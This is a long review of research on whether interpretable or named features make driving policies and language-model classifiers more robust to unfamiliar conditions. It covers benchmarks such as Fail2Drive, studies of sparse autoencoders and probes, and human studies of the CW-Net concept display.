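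Pretrained features improved the transformer's mean by 27 to 31 points. Nobody chose these features for readability, and the policies used them without any assigned meanings. Most of the gain came from the features of DINO, which involves no language. A test that compares a planner with named concepts to an opaque one therefore needs the same pretraining for both. Otherwise the concepts may get credit for gains that came from the pretrained network.

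Computing the features slowed each decision. The plain transformer took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the policies using DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 took roughly 40, 67 and 2,355. A car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres in 2,355 milliseconds, so the BLIP-2 policy, which was the most robust, could not drive at normal speed on that hardware.

The convolutional network's success rate fell from 100% in training conditions to 41% with the first change, then barely fell with further changes. The success rate of the transformer that saw 16 frames hardly fell with the first change, but it was only 61% in training conditions.

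The size of the drop also depended on which factor changed. Averaged over the policies, performance fell by 31 points when the scene changed from rural to urban and by 31 when it changed from day to night. It fell by 10 points when animals replaced cars and by 7 in light rain. Changing both rural to urban and day to night lowered performance by 29 points, less than the 62-point sum of the two separate drops. Changing both spring to summer and day to night lowered it by 81 points.

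The same pattern appears within a single policy, not only in averages over different policies, which can mislead. With BLIP-2 features, the car succeeded in 92.1% of rural night drives, 60.6% of urban day drives and 84.8% of urban night drives. It did much better in the city when it was also dark. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes important edges visible again. The recordings may also contribute, because VISTA uses a different recorded drive for each condition, possibly on an easier stretch of road.

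The choice of conditions explains why the policies with pretrained features seem to recover when a third factor changes. The BLIP-2 averages cover five conditions in which one factor changed, seven in which two changed and three in which three changed. Dry urban daylight, the hardest setting, accounts for one condition in each of the first two groups and none in the third. Without those two conditions, the averages would fall steadily as more factors change, from 96% to 92% to 90%.

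Some of the advice on training data has a similar weakness. The 11.8-point gain attributed to more recordings comes from comparing five spring recordings with 14 summer ones, so the season changed too. With only summer recordings, the gain was 4.8 points. Training in winter snow gave a 98% success rate when one factor changed, but only one condition listed in the study differs from winter snow in a single factor. It replaces cars with animals, which is one of the mildest changes.

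Adding variety to the training data helped in a hard case. When rural summer nights were added to training data from rural summer days, the BLIP-2 policy's success rate on dry urban days rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. But each episode lasted less than seven seconds, so even a high success rate is weak evidence of how a policy would perform over a whole journey.

### Randomly hiding half the features

Robustness can improve further without the features becoming easier to interpret. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) observed in *See Less, Drive Better* that the features of different image patches are highly redundant. A transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the feature for a patch showing a pedestrian also describes the rest of the scene. A driving policy can then learn to rely on accidental details that appear in many patches.

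Their remedy is to hide a random selection of patches in every frame so that the policy can't depend on any particular one. They trained in the same rural summer conditions and measured what share of each roughly 20-second episode the car drove before it left its lane, came too close to an object or pointed too far off course. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Input to the policy | Training conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
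|---|---|---|
| Camera image, without pretrained features | 100 | 55 |
| One pretrained feature vector per image region | 72 | 47 |
| Patch features from a vision-only network | 100 | 83 |
| BLIP-2 patch features, all patches | 100 | 84 |
| BLIP-2 patch features, random half | 100 | 90 |

Keeping 70% or 30% of the patches also helped, but slightly less than keeping half. The largest improvement was 20 points, on dry urban days. The policy then drove a real car along a park road and through an underground garage without further tuning.

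The second row is the closest to an object list. Software divided the image into regions, many of which presumably matched objects, and computed one feature vector for each. This policy did worst, even in training conditions. Mallak and colleagues suspect that the software missed parts of the image and so removed information the car needed. That would mean the list was incomplete, which violates one of the conditions for transfer. The result shows a risk in how a scene is divided up, but it doesn't test named features, because the regions had no names.

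Names did help the researchers produce more varied training data, though the policy itself didn't use them. BLIP-2's features share a space with text, so the researchers could find the patches that showed a tree and replace their features with those for "house". Further training on scenes altered this way added 1.7 points on average in the conditions where the policy still had room to improve.

### Weather, time of day and road type in words

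Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OT-Drive*, put named features inside the system itself. Its task is to mark the parts of an off-road image that a vehicle can drive over. One part of the network estimates the weather *w*, the time of day *t* and the type of road *r* from the image *x*, and treats the three as independent:

*P*(*w*, *t*, *r* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*w* | *x*) *P*(*t* | *x*) *P*(*r* | *x*).

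If the training data includes snowy days and dry nights but no snowy nights, the formula can still assign a high probability to "snow, night, dirt road". A language encoder turns each combination into a list of numbers, and the system averages these lists, weighted by probability. The average, which Zhao and colleagues call a scene anchor, then guides how the system labels the image.

The scores measure how well the marked area overlapped with the true one. On the first collection of images, a version without anchors scored 92.1% for familiar combinations of conditions and 73.1% for new ones. With anchors, the scores were 94.4% and 94.1%. On a second collection, anchors raised the score for new combinations from 83.5% to 89.3%.

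This is some of the more direct evidence that named features help with new combinations. But the new combinations came from only two scenes in the first collection and four in the second, and the system was scored on labelled images, not on driving. The version with anchors also learned from labels for weather, time and road type. A fair control would use the same labels in an extra task, or give the system anchors without names. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the list of possible scenes is fixed in advance, so the system would have to classify a volcanic ash field, for example, as one of the known road types.

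### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

Two recorded drives may differ in more than the factor a researcher wants to study. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this by using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar element. The 17 new classes of scenario include animals crossing the road, oddly parked cars and completely blocked roads.

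The benchmark gives each model a driving score *D*, which reflects progress and traffic violations, and a success rate *S*. The table reports their harmonic mean, 2*DS*/(*D* + *S*), which is low if either is low. The last column shows the change from the familiar routes.

| Model | What a person can read | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Planned path | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
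| UniAD | Maps of collision risk | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Text | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Detected objects | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | Text | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Detected objects | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object list, used as input | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |

Several models produce readable intermediate outputs, but PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case of a learned policy that bases its decisions on them. It receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. It was the best model on familiar routes but had the largest relative drop in performance on changed ones, where TransFuser++ overtook it using only a camera and a laser scanner. The models differ in sensors, size and training data, so we can't tell from the ranking what caused the drop, but the result shows that a correct object list is not enough to make a learned policy robust.

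The failures suggest that PlanT 2.0 had learned shortcuts based on objects. At construction sites, it relied on the traffic cones beside the obstacle. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign, the model's score fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its lane, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might. In these cases the model had correct information about the objects but had learned the wrong rule, whereas the image classifiers had mostly failed by misidentifying their concepts.

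When an obstacle blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%. Its training had included only obstacles that a car could pass, so the policy had never learned to stop and wait. Across the four strongest models, scores fell by 54% on average in scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, but by 7% in those where the car only had to brake for an unfamiliar-looking object.

A rule-based planner, PDMLite-F2D, lost only 1.7%. It also received true object positions, and people can read its rules, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its score confirms that a car can complete the routes, but does not measure how well readable rules work in situations their programmers did not foresee.

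Displayed objects were also an unreliable guide to what a car would do. In one blocked-road test, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. It often displayed oddly parked cars in the wrong orientation but still sometimes steered around them. TransFuser++ predicts its driving plan alongside its perception outputs, not from them.

### Driving models that reason in words

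Text could in principle overcome one limit of a fixed concept list, which is that someone has to add each concept before the car encounters it. A language model's vocabulary already includes "duck", "broom" and "wheelchair". Some driving models therefore build on networks pretrained on images and text, and generate text that describes the scene or explains the planned action.

Two of the models in Fail2Drive take this approach. SimLingo uses one front camera and can output descriptions of the scene. Orion combines six camera views and passes the result to a language model, which supports several tasks and guides a separate planner. Orion had the smallest relative drop of the seven models, but scored only 52.5 on familiar routes. SimLingo scored 80.9 on those routes and had the second-largest drop.

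One of SimLingo's worst results came when a small group of pedestrians walked along its lane. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its accompanying text often claimed that it was following a car or cyclist that did not exist. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language used in training. The model could use words for pedestrians, but its training had taught it to describe itself as following vehicles.

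In another test, a wall across the road carried a printed picture of a road. SimLingo planned a path into the picture and correctly identified a vehicle shown in it, a description that would have reassured a passenger when the car was about to hit the wall. The four strongest models all failed in the wall scenarios, so the weakness was not specific to models that use language.

The scores sometimes made the errors look more serious than they were. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases. It had usually recognised the sign and stopped, but too far from the line for the simulator to count the stop.

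Pretraining on language alone doesn't make a model a competent driver. Mallak and Maalouf note that language models have driven poorly when they weren't trained to drive. To find out whether reasoning in words helps, a study would have to compare SimLingo or Orion with a copy that had the same pretraining and driving data but produced no text. It would also have to edit the model's text and check whether the car's action changed. Fail2Drive did neither because it was designed to compare existing models.

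### An experiment that would isolate interpretability

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained the same driving network, TCP, with and without an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of the image. For *n* features, the term is

*L* = −Σ max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ),

where the sum runs over positions in the image, and *s*ₖ measures how strongly feature *k* concentrates on a position. Training lowers *L*, which pushes the features to peak in different places.

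In two towns absent from training, the extra term raised the driving score from 53.1 to 61.9. Collisions with fixed structures fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Adding the same term to another network raised its score from 19.7 to 29.6.

The researchers conclude that better interpretability goes along with fewer violations, but the evidence that the features became interpretable is limited. They didn't name any features, but compared the image areas that mattered most to the network with the true positions of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. The share of these objects inside those areas rose from 6–9% to 27–33%, depending on the town. But the share of the areas that fell on such objects stayed at 1–2%, so the areas must have become much larger, and they were still mostly background. The extra term may also have helped simply by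 making the features less redundant, as hiding random patches did.

To isolate interpretability, researchers would have to train at least four versions of the same policy:

- *Opaque*: the policy decides through a small set of numbers without concept labels.
- *Labels only*: the network also learns to predict named concepts, but the decision does not pass through them.
- *Named concepts*: the policy decides only through the predicted concepts, as CW-Net's last stage does.
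- *Scrambled concepts*: the policy receives the same concept values after a fixed, reversible mixing, so that no single number has a meaning.

All four would need the same pretraining, driving data, network size and reward, and several training runs each. The researchers would have to fix the list of concepts before seeing the tests, so that they could not tailor the list to them. They would then test all four on matched closed-loop routes with changed details, new combinations and missing features.

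The labels would have helped if the second version beat the first, and deciding through concepts would have helped if the third beat the second. Comparing the third and fourth would isolate the effect of readability, because both policies would have the same information. A neural policy would probably do about equally well with either, because its first layer can learn to undo the mixing. A decision tree would probably do worse with the scrambled values, just as most trees in the Atari games did worse without named relations.

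Readable features could still improve the car's behaviour by helping people repair it, as they did when researchers removed the opponent from Pong. Testing this would also require giving engineers equal time to inspect and correct the named and scrambled versions, then testing both under new changes.

None of these studies ran all four versions or compared named concepts with scrambled ones. Most of the tools for such an experiment already exist. CARLA records the class and position of every object, which would supply many of the concept labels, and Fail2Drive includes tools for building more matched routes.

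## Experiments that read or edit features inside opaque networks

People can train an opaque network as usual and look for interpretable features in it afterwards, instead of choosing and labelling concepts in advance. They can then edit those features, for instance by switching off one that tracks a spurious cue, or read them to judge things such as whether the network is about to make a mistake. Most of the controlled tests use language models, which process text as *tokens* (words or parts of words).

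### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number inside a network rarely has a single meaning. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network keeps track of more quantities than it has numbers, so it stores each quantity as a direction, a pattern across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations *x* by *Dz*, tries to recover these directions as the columns of its dictionary *D*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of

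‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ,

if every direction has length one and no entry of *z* is negative (a constant term is left out here). The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

Suppose a driving network represents the scene ahead with two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions: "car ahead" (1, 0), "red light" (0, 1) and "cyclist" (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of "car ahead" and 4 of "red light", or from 5 units of "cyclist". With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours using "cyclist" alone.

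If the dictionary had no direction for cyclists, the autoencoder would still reconstruct the activations almost perfectly. A person reading the features would see a car and a red light but no cyclist, even though the network represented one. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size. When all directions were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered three out of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three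 recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%.

The autoencoders found almost only the most common directions. This is a serious weakness for an autonomous system, because the features that matter in an unusual situation are likely to be rare in the data.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models, where nobody knows the true directions. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the ordinary ones. One version allowed each direction to turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, so it could still learn a good deal. Even so, the results show that high scores on these tests do not establish that a feature has its stated meaning.

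Some features respond to a concept in forms that were absent from the autoencoder's training data. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The autoencoder was trained only on text, yet a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to images of the bridge.

This is evidence that a feature can represent something more general than a set of words, but it doesn't show that the model coped with novelty, because Claude 3 Sonnet could already process images and only the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues also chose the feature because it was easy to interpret. They caution that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features match the model's computation. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active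 in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Removing features from a biased classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse features to correct a classifier that had learned a spurious cue. The classifier, built on the very small language model Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did.

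Their method, SHIFT, first identifies the features that affect the classifier's answers. If *m* measures the classifier's error on a biography *x*, the effect of feature *i* is

*m*(*x* with *z*ᵢ set to 0) − *m*(*x*).

Repeating this calculation for every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from the network's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each feature alters the error. They found 67 influential features. For each one, they read the texts in which it was most active and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of these features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, including some that promoted words associated with women. They could then retrain the edited classifier on the same biased data.

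The test used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives percentages. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50 means that the classifier did not use gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
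| Decides from similarity to listed concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed by people, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the gender features raised accuracy in the worst group from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining then raised it to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining probably helped because the classifier could no longer rely on the gender features and had to make better use of the remaining ones.

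Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, which are the network's own numbers, so they could not choose which to remove by reading them. When they used the balanced labels to choose neurons, the worst group reached only 41.5%. Choosing sparse features in the same way, without interpreting them, gave 62.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the autoencoder separating gender from profession. Because the features were readable, people could also choose them without the balanced labels, which engineers often lack.

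This is some of the best evidence that readable features can help people make a system act better in combinations absent from its training, but it comes from one small model and one pair of professions. Marks and colleagues say SHIFT does not require anyone to know the misleading cue in advance. But in this test they had created the bias themselves and then judged the features, so they knew to look for gender. In a stricter test, people who did not know what was wrong with the data would judge the features.

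Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to remove concepts during training instead of afterwards. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, applies when developers train an existing language model further on a narrower set of examples. If *v* is the direction of an unwanted concept and has length one, removing it changes the activations from *x* to

*x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*.

While this direction is blocked, the model can't use it to reduce its training error and has to fit the examples another way. The aim is to change how the model generalises to situations outside those examples. In the biography task, this would mean blocking gender before the classifier learned to use it.

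The method requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept, and the direction has to capture it fully, because the model could still learn to use whatever remains. Lee and colleagues point out that editing one feature often affects several behaviours, that the same edit may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that different features can appear to control the same behaviour. The "car ahead" feature that also influenced a driving network's traffic-light score is an example of the first problem.

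### Sparse and ordinary probes on shifted data

People can also read a network without editing it. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to detect something, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations:

*P*(present) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into a probability, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. A sparse probe replaces *x* with a few entries of *z*. Because it uses only a few features, each with an apparent meaning, researchers hoped that it would be less likely to pick up spurious cues.

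*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 tasks. The sparse probes used up to 128 features, the ones whose average values differed most between the two classes. The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Eight tasks used test data that differed from the training data, such as translated sentences, altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The ordinary probes generally did better on these tasks. They also did better when training data was scarce, labels were noisy or one class was rare.

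To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance on three of the shifted tasks, so they could drop the ones that looked spurious. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight of its features. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

The larger problem was that relevant features did not carry over. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", seemed right, but the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues found many features that responded to the same concept in several languages. A person therefore can't judge from a feature's name how broadly it applies. Lee and colleagues cite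 a similar case, where a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from other collections and included rewordings absent from training. The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Sparse probes with about 20 features classified familiar examples almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

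Some of the necessary information was missing from the features. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test examples and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The second drop is about 27 times as large, and a test on familiar data alone would not have shown it.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts it requires. The dictionary may also represent spurious cues as well as it represents relevant ones, so limiting a probe to a few features would not favor the relevant ones. This last possibility is a strong objection to the original hope, because a feature for "question mark" is as easy to interpret as one for "request for a weapon".

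Question marks were a spurious cue in Smith and colleagues' data because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers noticed this after finding that one of the best features for telling the two classes apart seemed to respond to question marks. They corrected the formatting before the main comparison. The correction also helped the ordinary probe, so the results understate what the sparse features contributed. The researchers were unsure whether they would have noticed the problem without those features.

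Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in data meant to separate human writing from a chatbot's. A feature for punctuation distinguished the two well because the chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop. However, they could find the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by running it over a large collection of other text and examining the tokens it responded to most strongly.

In these experiments, features learned from labels did better on unfamiliar data than features learned without labels and named afterwards. This is not evidence against readable features in general, because an ordinary probe is readable too, since people state what it should detect and check it against labels.

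The strength of the baseline also matters. When Kantamneni and colleagues let sparse probes use every token in a text instead of only the last, the sparse probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after its results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's move towards methods it could test on measurable tasks.

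### Predicting whether a model will be right

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system may need to know only whether it is solving the problem in its usual way, rather than everything it detects. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A natural method is to check whether the price is above the lower bound, check whether it is below the upper bound, and answer yes if both are true. To find where the model stores the result of one check, the researchers run it on two questions. They then replace part of the first question's activations, *r*₁, with the corresponding part of the second's, *r*₂:

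*r* = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*)*r*₁ + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *r*₂.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the matrix *Q* selects the part to replace. Training adjusts *Q* until the replacement changes the model's answer as the proposed method predicts. For example, if the first price lies within its bounds and the second is below its lower bound, copying the result of the lower-bound check from the second to the first should change the answer for the first from yes to no. People have then stated what the stored result means and tested that meaning by changing the result.

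Huang and colleagues predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly by copying the stored result from that question into several earlier questions that the model answered correctly. They count how often the resulting answers match those the proposed method would give. If they usually match, the model is probably solving the new question in its usual way.

The researchers compared this causal check with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. Half the test answers were correct. The table gives some of the AUC scores. For the confidence score and the causal check, it shows the best version of each in each case.

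| Test | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar questions | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, lira sign instead of dollar sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, familiar questions | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, familiar questions | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |

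On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe was the best of the three. When the currency sign changed, it did only slightly better than guessing, while the causal check remained useful. The causal check did best in eight of the ten kinds of change, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods.

They also trained the same kind of probe on different parts of the activations, which separates the effect of the features from the effect of the method that uses them. Averaged over the ten changes, the AUC was 0.78 for probes on the causally tested variables, 0.71 for probes on the end of the question and 0.68 for probes on the activations outside those variables. The tested variables therefore helped even without the copying procedure, though not for every change.

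This is good evidence that knowing a network's internal mechanism can make its failures easier to predict. The probe experiments do not contradict it. In those experiments, researchers mostly named a feature based on the texts in which it was active, while Huang and colleagues required each variable to change the answer in a predicted way. The tasks also differed, so the results do not directly compare the two approaches.

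The method depends on people knowing how the model solves the task. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they knew only a small part of the mechanism, and the causal check had little or no advantage. The tests also mostly changed details irrelevant to the answer, so they do not show whether the check would work if the question depended on something the model could not represent.

### The same methods in robots and cars

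In 2026, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to *vision-language-action policies*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses them to detect and explain failed attempts at a task. In that paper, each layer of the policy produces one list of numbers for each image patch, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action, and the autoencoder splits every list into features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) is about steering robots through such features and using them to shape training data.

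Driving networks differ more from language models because many have no language component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) therefore treats as an open question whether sparse autoencoders reveal anything useful in them. It tests whether the autoencoders' features match the car's motion and the visible scene, and whether changing those features alters the car's behaviour.

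In a study of driving networks, Motzkus and Bernhard required each dictionary direction to be a mixture of activations the network had produced. They also arranged the features so that a small subset captures general properties of a scene and larger subsets add specific ones. An engineer could inspect the general features first, but a rare object would probably be represented only by the specific ones, if at all.

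Weaknesses that come from the mathematics of autoencoders should carry over from language models to vehicles. An autoencoder is trained to minimise its average error over the training data, and a separate direction for something that appears in one scene out of a million barely reduces that error. In the duck chase, the autoencoder might represent the woman's wheelchair with its bicycle feature even if the driving network distinguished the two.

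The size of an improvement is less likely to carry over to driving. In the biography task, gender was never relevant to the right answer, so removing it completely did no harm. Cues in driving are often misleading in one place and useful in another. PlanT 2.0 relied too heavily on traffic cones, but it could not safely ignore them altogether because they also mark real construction sites. An edit would have to change how the planner uses the feature, and engineers would need to test it in a closed loop.

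Predicting correctness is also harder for a car, because several paths through a junction may be acceptable, whereas a question about prices has one right answer. Researchers would first have to define a failure, for example as a collision within the next five seconds. Extra runs of the network also take time. If one run takes 40 milliseconds, ten more in sequence take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware.

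Researchers could still run an experiment like that of Huang and colleagues. Suppose they find the part of a driving network that represents "person in lane". They could copy its value from an unfamiliar scene into several familiar scenes with an empty road. If the unfamiliar scene contains a person in the lane and the network represents that person in the usual way, the car should brake in all the familiar scenes. If it does not, researchers would have reason to distrust the network's decision in the unfamiliar scene.

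This check could miss an error if the network lacks a feature it needs. Suppose only the duck is in the road and the network has no feature for animals. The network correctly registers that no person is in the lane, and the car drives on. When researchers copy that value into the familiar scenes, the car drives on there too, as the proposed method predicts. The check would then count the decision as correct even though the car was heading for the duck.

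## Studies of people who are shown the features

Researchers have to test on people whether named features help a safety driver foresee failures, because the answer depends on the person as well as the network. Engineers who study a network's features can run it many times and take days over the results, while a safety driver has a few words on a screen and perhaps a second or two to use them.

### CW-Net on the test track

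Kenny and colleagues, who first described CW-Net in 2024, published their results in *Nature* in September 2026. They started with a trained planner from the robotaxi company Motional, which ranks possible paths by reward. Its last layer computed the rewards from an internal summary of the scene, *h*. They replaced that layer with two new parts:

*c* = *g*(*h*) and reward = *f*(*c*).

The classifier *g* predicts named concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the new reward layer *f* takes only those concepts as input, which creates a concept bottleneck inside a finished planner. MIT News reports that the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed CW-Net to mimic the decisions of existing planners.

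In the 2024 version of the paper, CW-Net's driving metrics stayed within 1% of the original planner's, as one would expect from a system built to imitate it. Because CW-Net did not improve the driving, any benefit has to come from what people do with the displayed concepts.

The track tests produced three surprising situations, one with parked vehicles, one with a traffic cone and one with a cyclist. Tomov (2026) describes the last two in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. Tomov, who works for Motional and is one of the paper's authors, says the tests used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps.

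The car repeatedly stopped near the traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Removing the cone was enough to refute the driver's explanation, but the display suggested a new one, that the car was reacting as if a stopped vehicle were ahead. With that explanation, the driver could expect the car to stop at the same place again.

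The car also stopped whenever it approached the cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the reading for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. According to a newsletter article, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, later analysis showed that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to use cyclists as an input. The planner had chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

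This is the stronger case for showing people the features, because the car's behaviour looked safe. Someone who judged the planner by its successful stops would have trusted it more with every run. But the display revealed the gap only because "close to cyclist" was on the list of concepts. If the planner had ignored ducks, a display without a concept for animals would have shown nothing unusual.

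### What "causally faithful" covers

Tomov and MIT News both call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. This is true in the sense that the displayed concepts are the reward layer's only input, so the planner uses them to rank its paths. When a language model runs alongside a separate planner and describes the drive, its description may not reflect how the planner chose a path.

A concept can accurately reflect what the planner acted on and still be wrong about the road. In the cone test, "approaching stopped vehicle" was false, but it was useful to the driver because the planner had acted on the same error.

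In the 2024 version, the concept classifier had an F1 score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. A classifier would get this score if it found 90% of the true cases but only 19% of its alerts were right, or if those percentages were reversed. In the first case, drivers would learn to ignore the alerts. In the second, a low reading for "close to cyclist" would be weak evidence of a fault in the planner, because the reading would usually be low even when a cyclist was close and the planner was working normally. In the track test, it took further analysis to establish why the reading was low.

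The planner may drive as well as the original despite misreading its concepts so often because of leakage, in which concept values carry information that their names don't describe. A person who reasons from the names would then sometimes predict the wrong manoeuvre, even though the numbers on the screen determined what the planner did. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a model's probabilities for its final answers can also be well calibrated while the concepts behind them are unreliable.

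Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. His own cyclist example contradicts this, since the emergency system triggered the braking, not a concept in the planner. The explanations cover only the planner's choice of path, which is part of what determines the car's movement. They also describe the rebuilt planner, not the original. The two planners' average driving metrics are within 1% of each other, but they might still choose different paths in a given scene.

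### Predicting the car's behaviour in online studies

The track cases show that a display can correct a driver's belief, but not how often it would. Kenny and colleagues ran online studies to investigate this. In one study of 120 people, reported in the 2024 version, mean agreement with a wrong belief about the car was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. This difference is large, but a display that made people doubt everything they believed about the car would also lower their agreement with the wrong belief.

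The Rundown describes different studies in the *Nature* version. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and included 99 people in its analysis after attention checks. The researchers reported that explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. Speed and steering information is a sensible control, because any extra information on a screen might make people pay closer attention.

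These results support the claim that named features make a system easier to predict, at least in the situations tested. They are less informative about failures on the road. The public-road recordings for the 99-person study came from a car that a person was driving, so the planner's mistakes could not lead the car into danger. The participants also watched a screen rather than supervising a moving car. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few scenarios and only one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

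### Transparent models and unusual apartments

A person who can predict a model well may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same details of each apartment and, for nearly all apartments, the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

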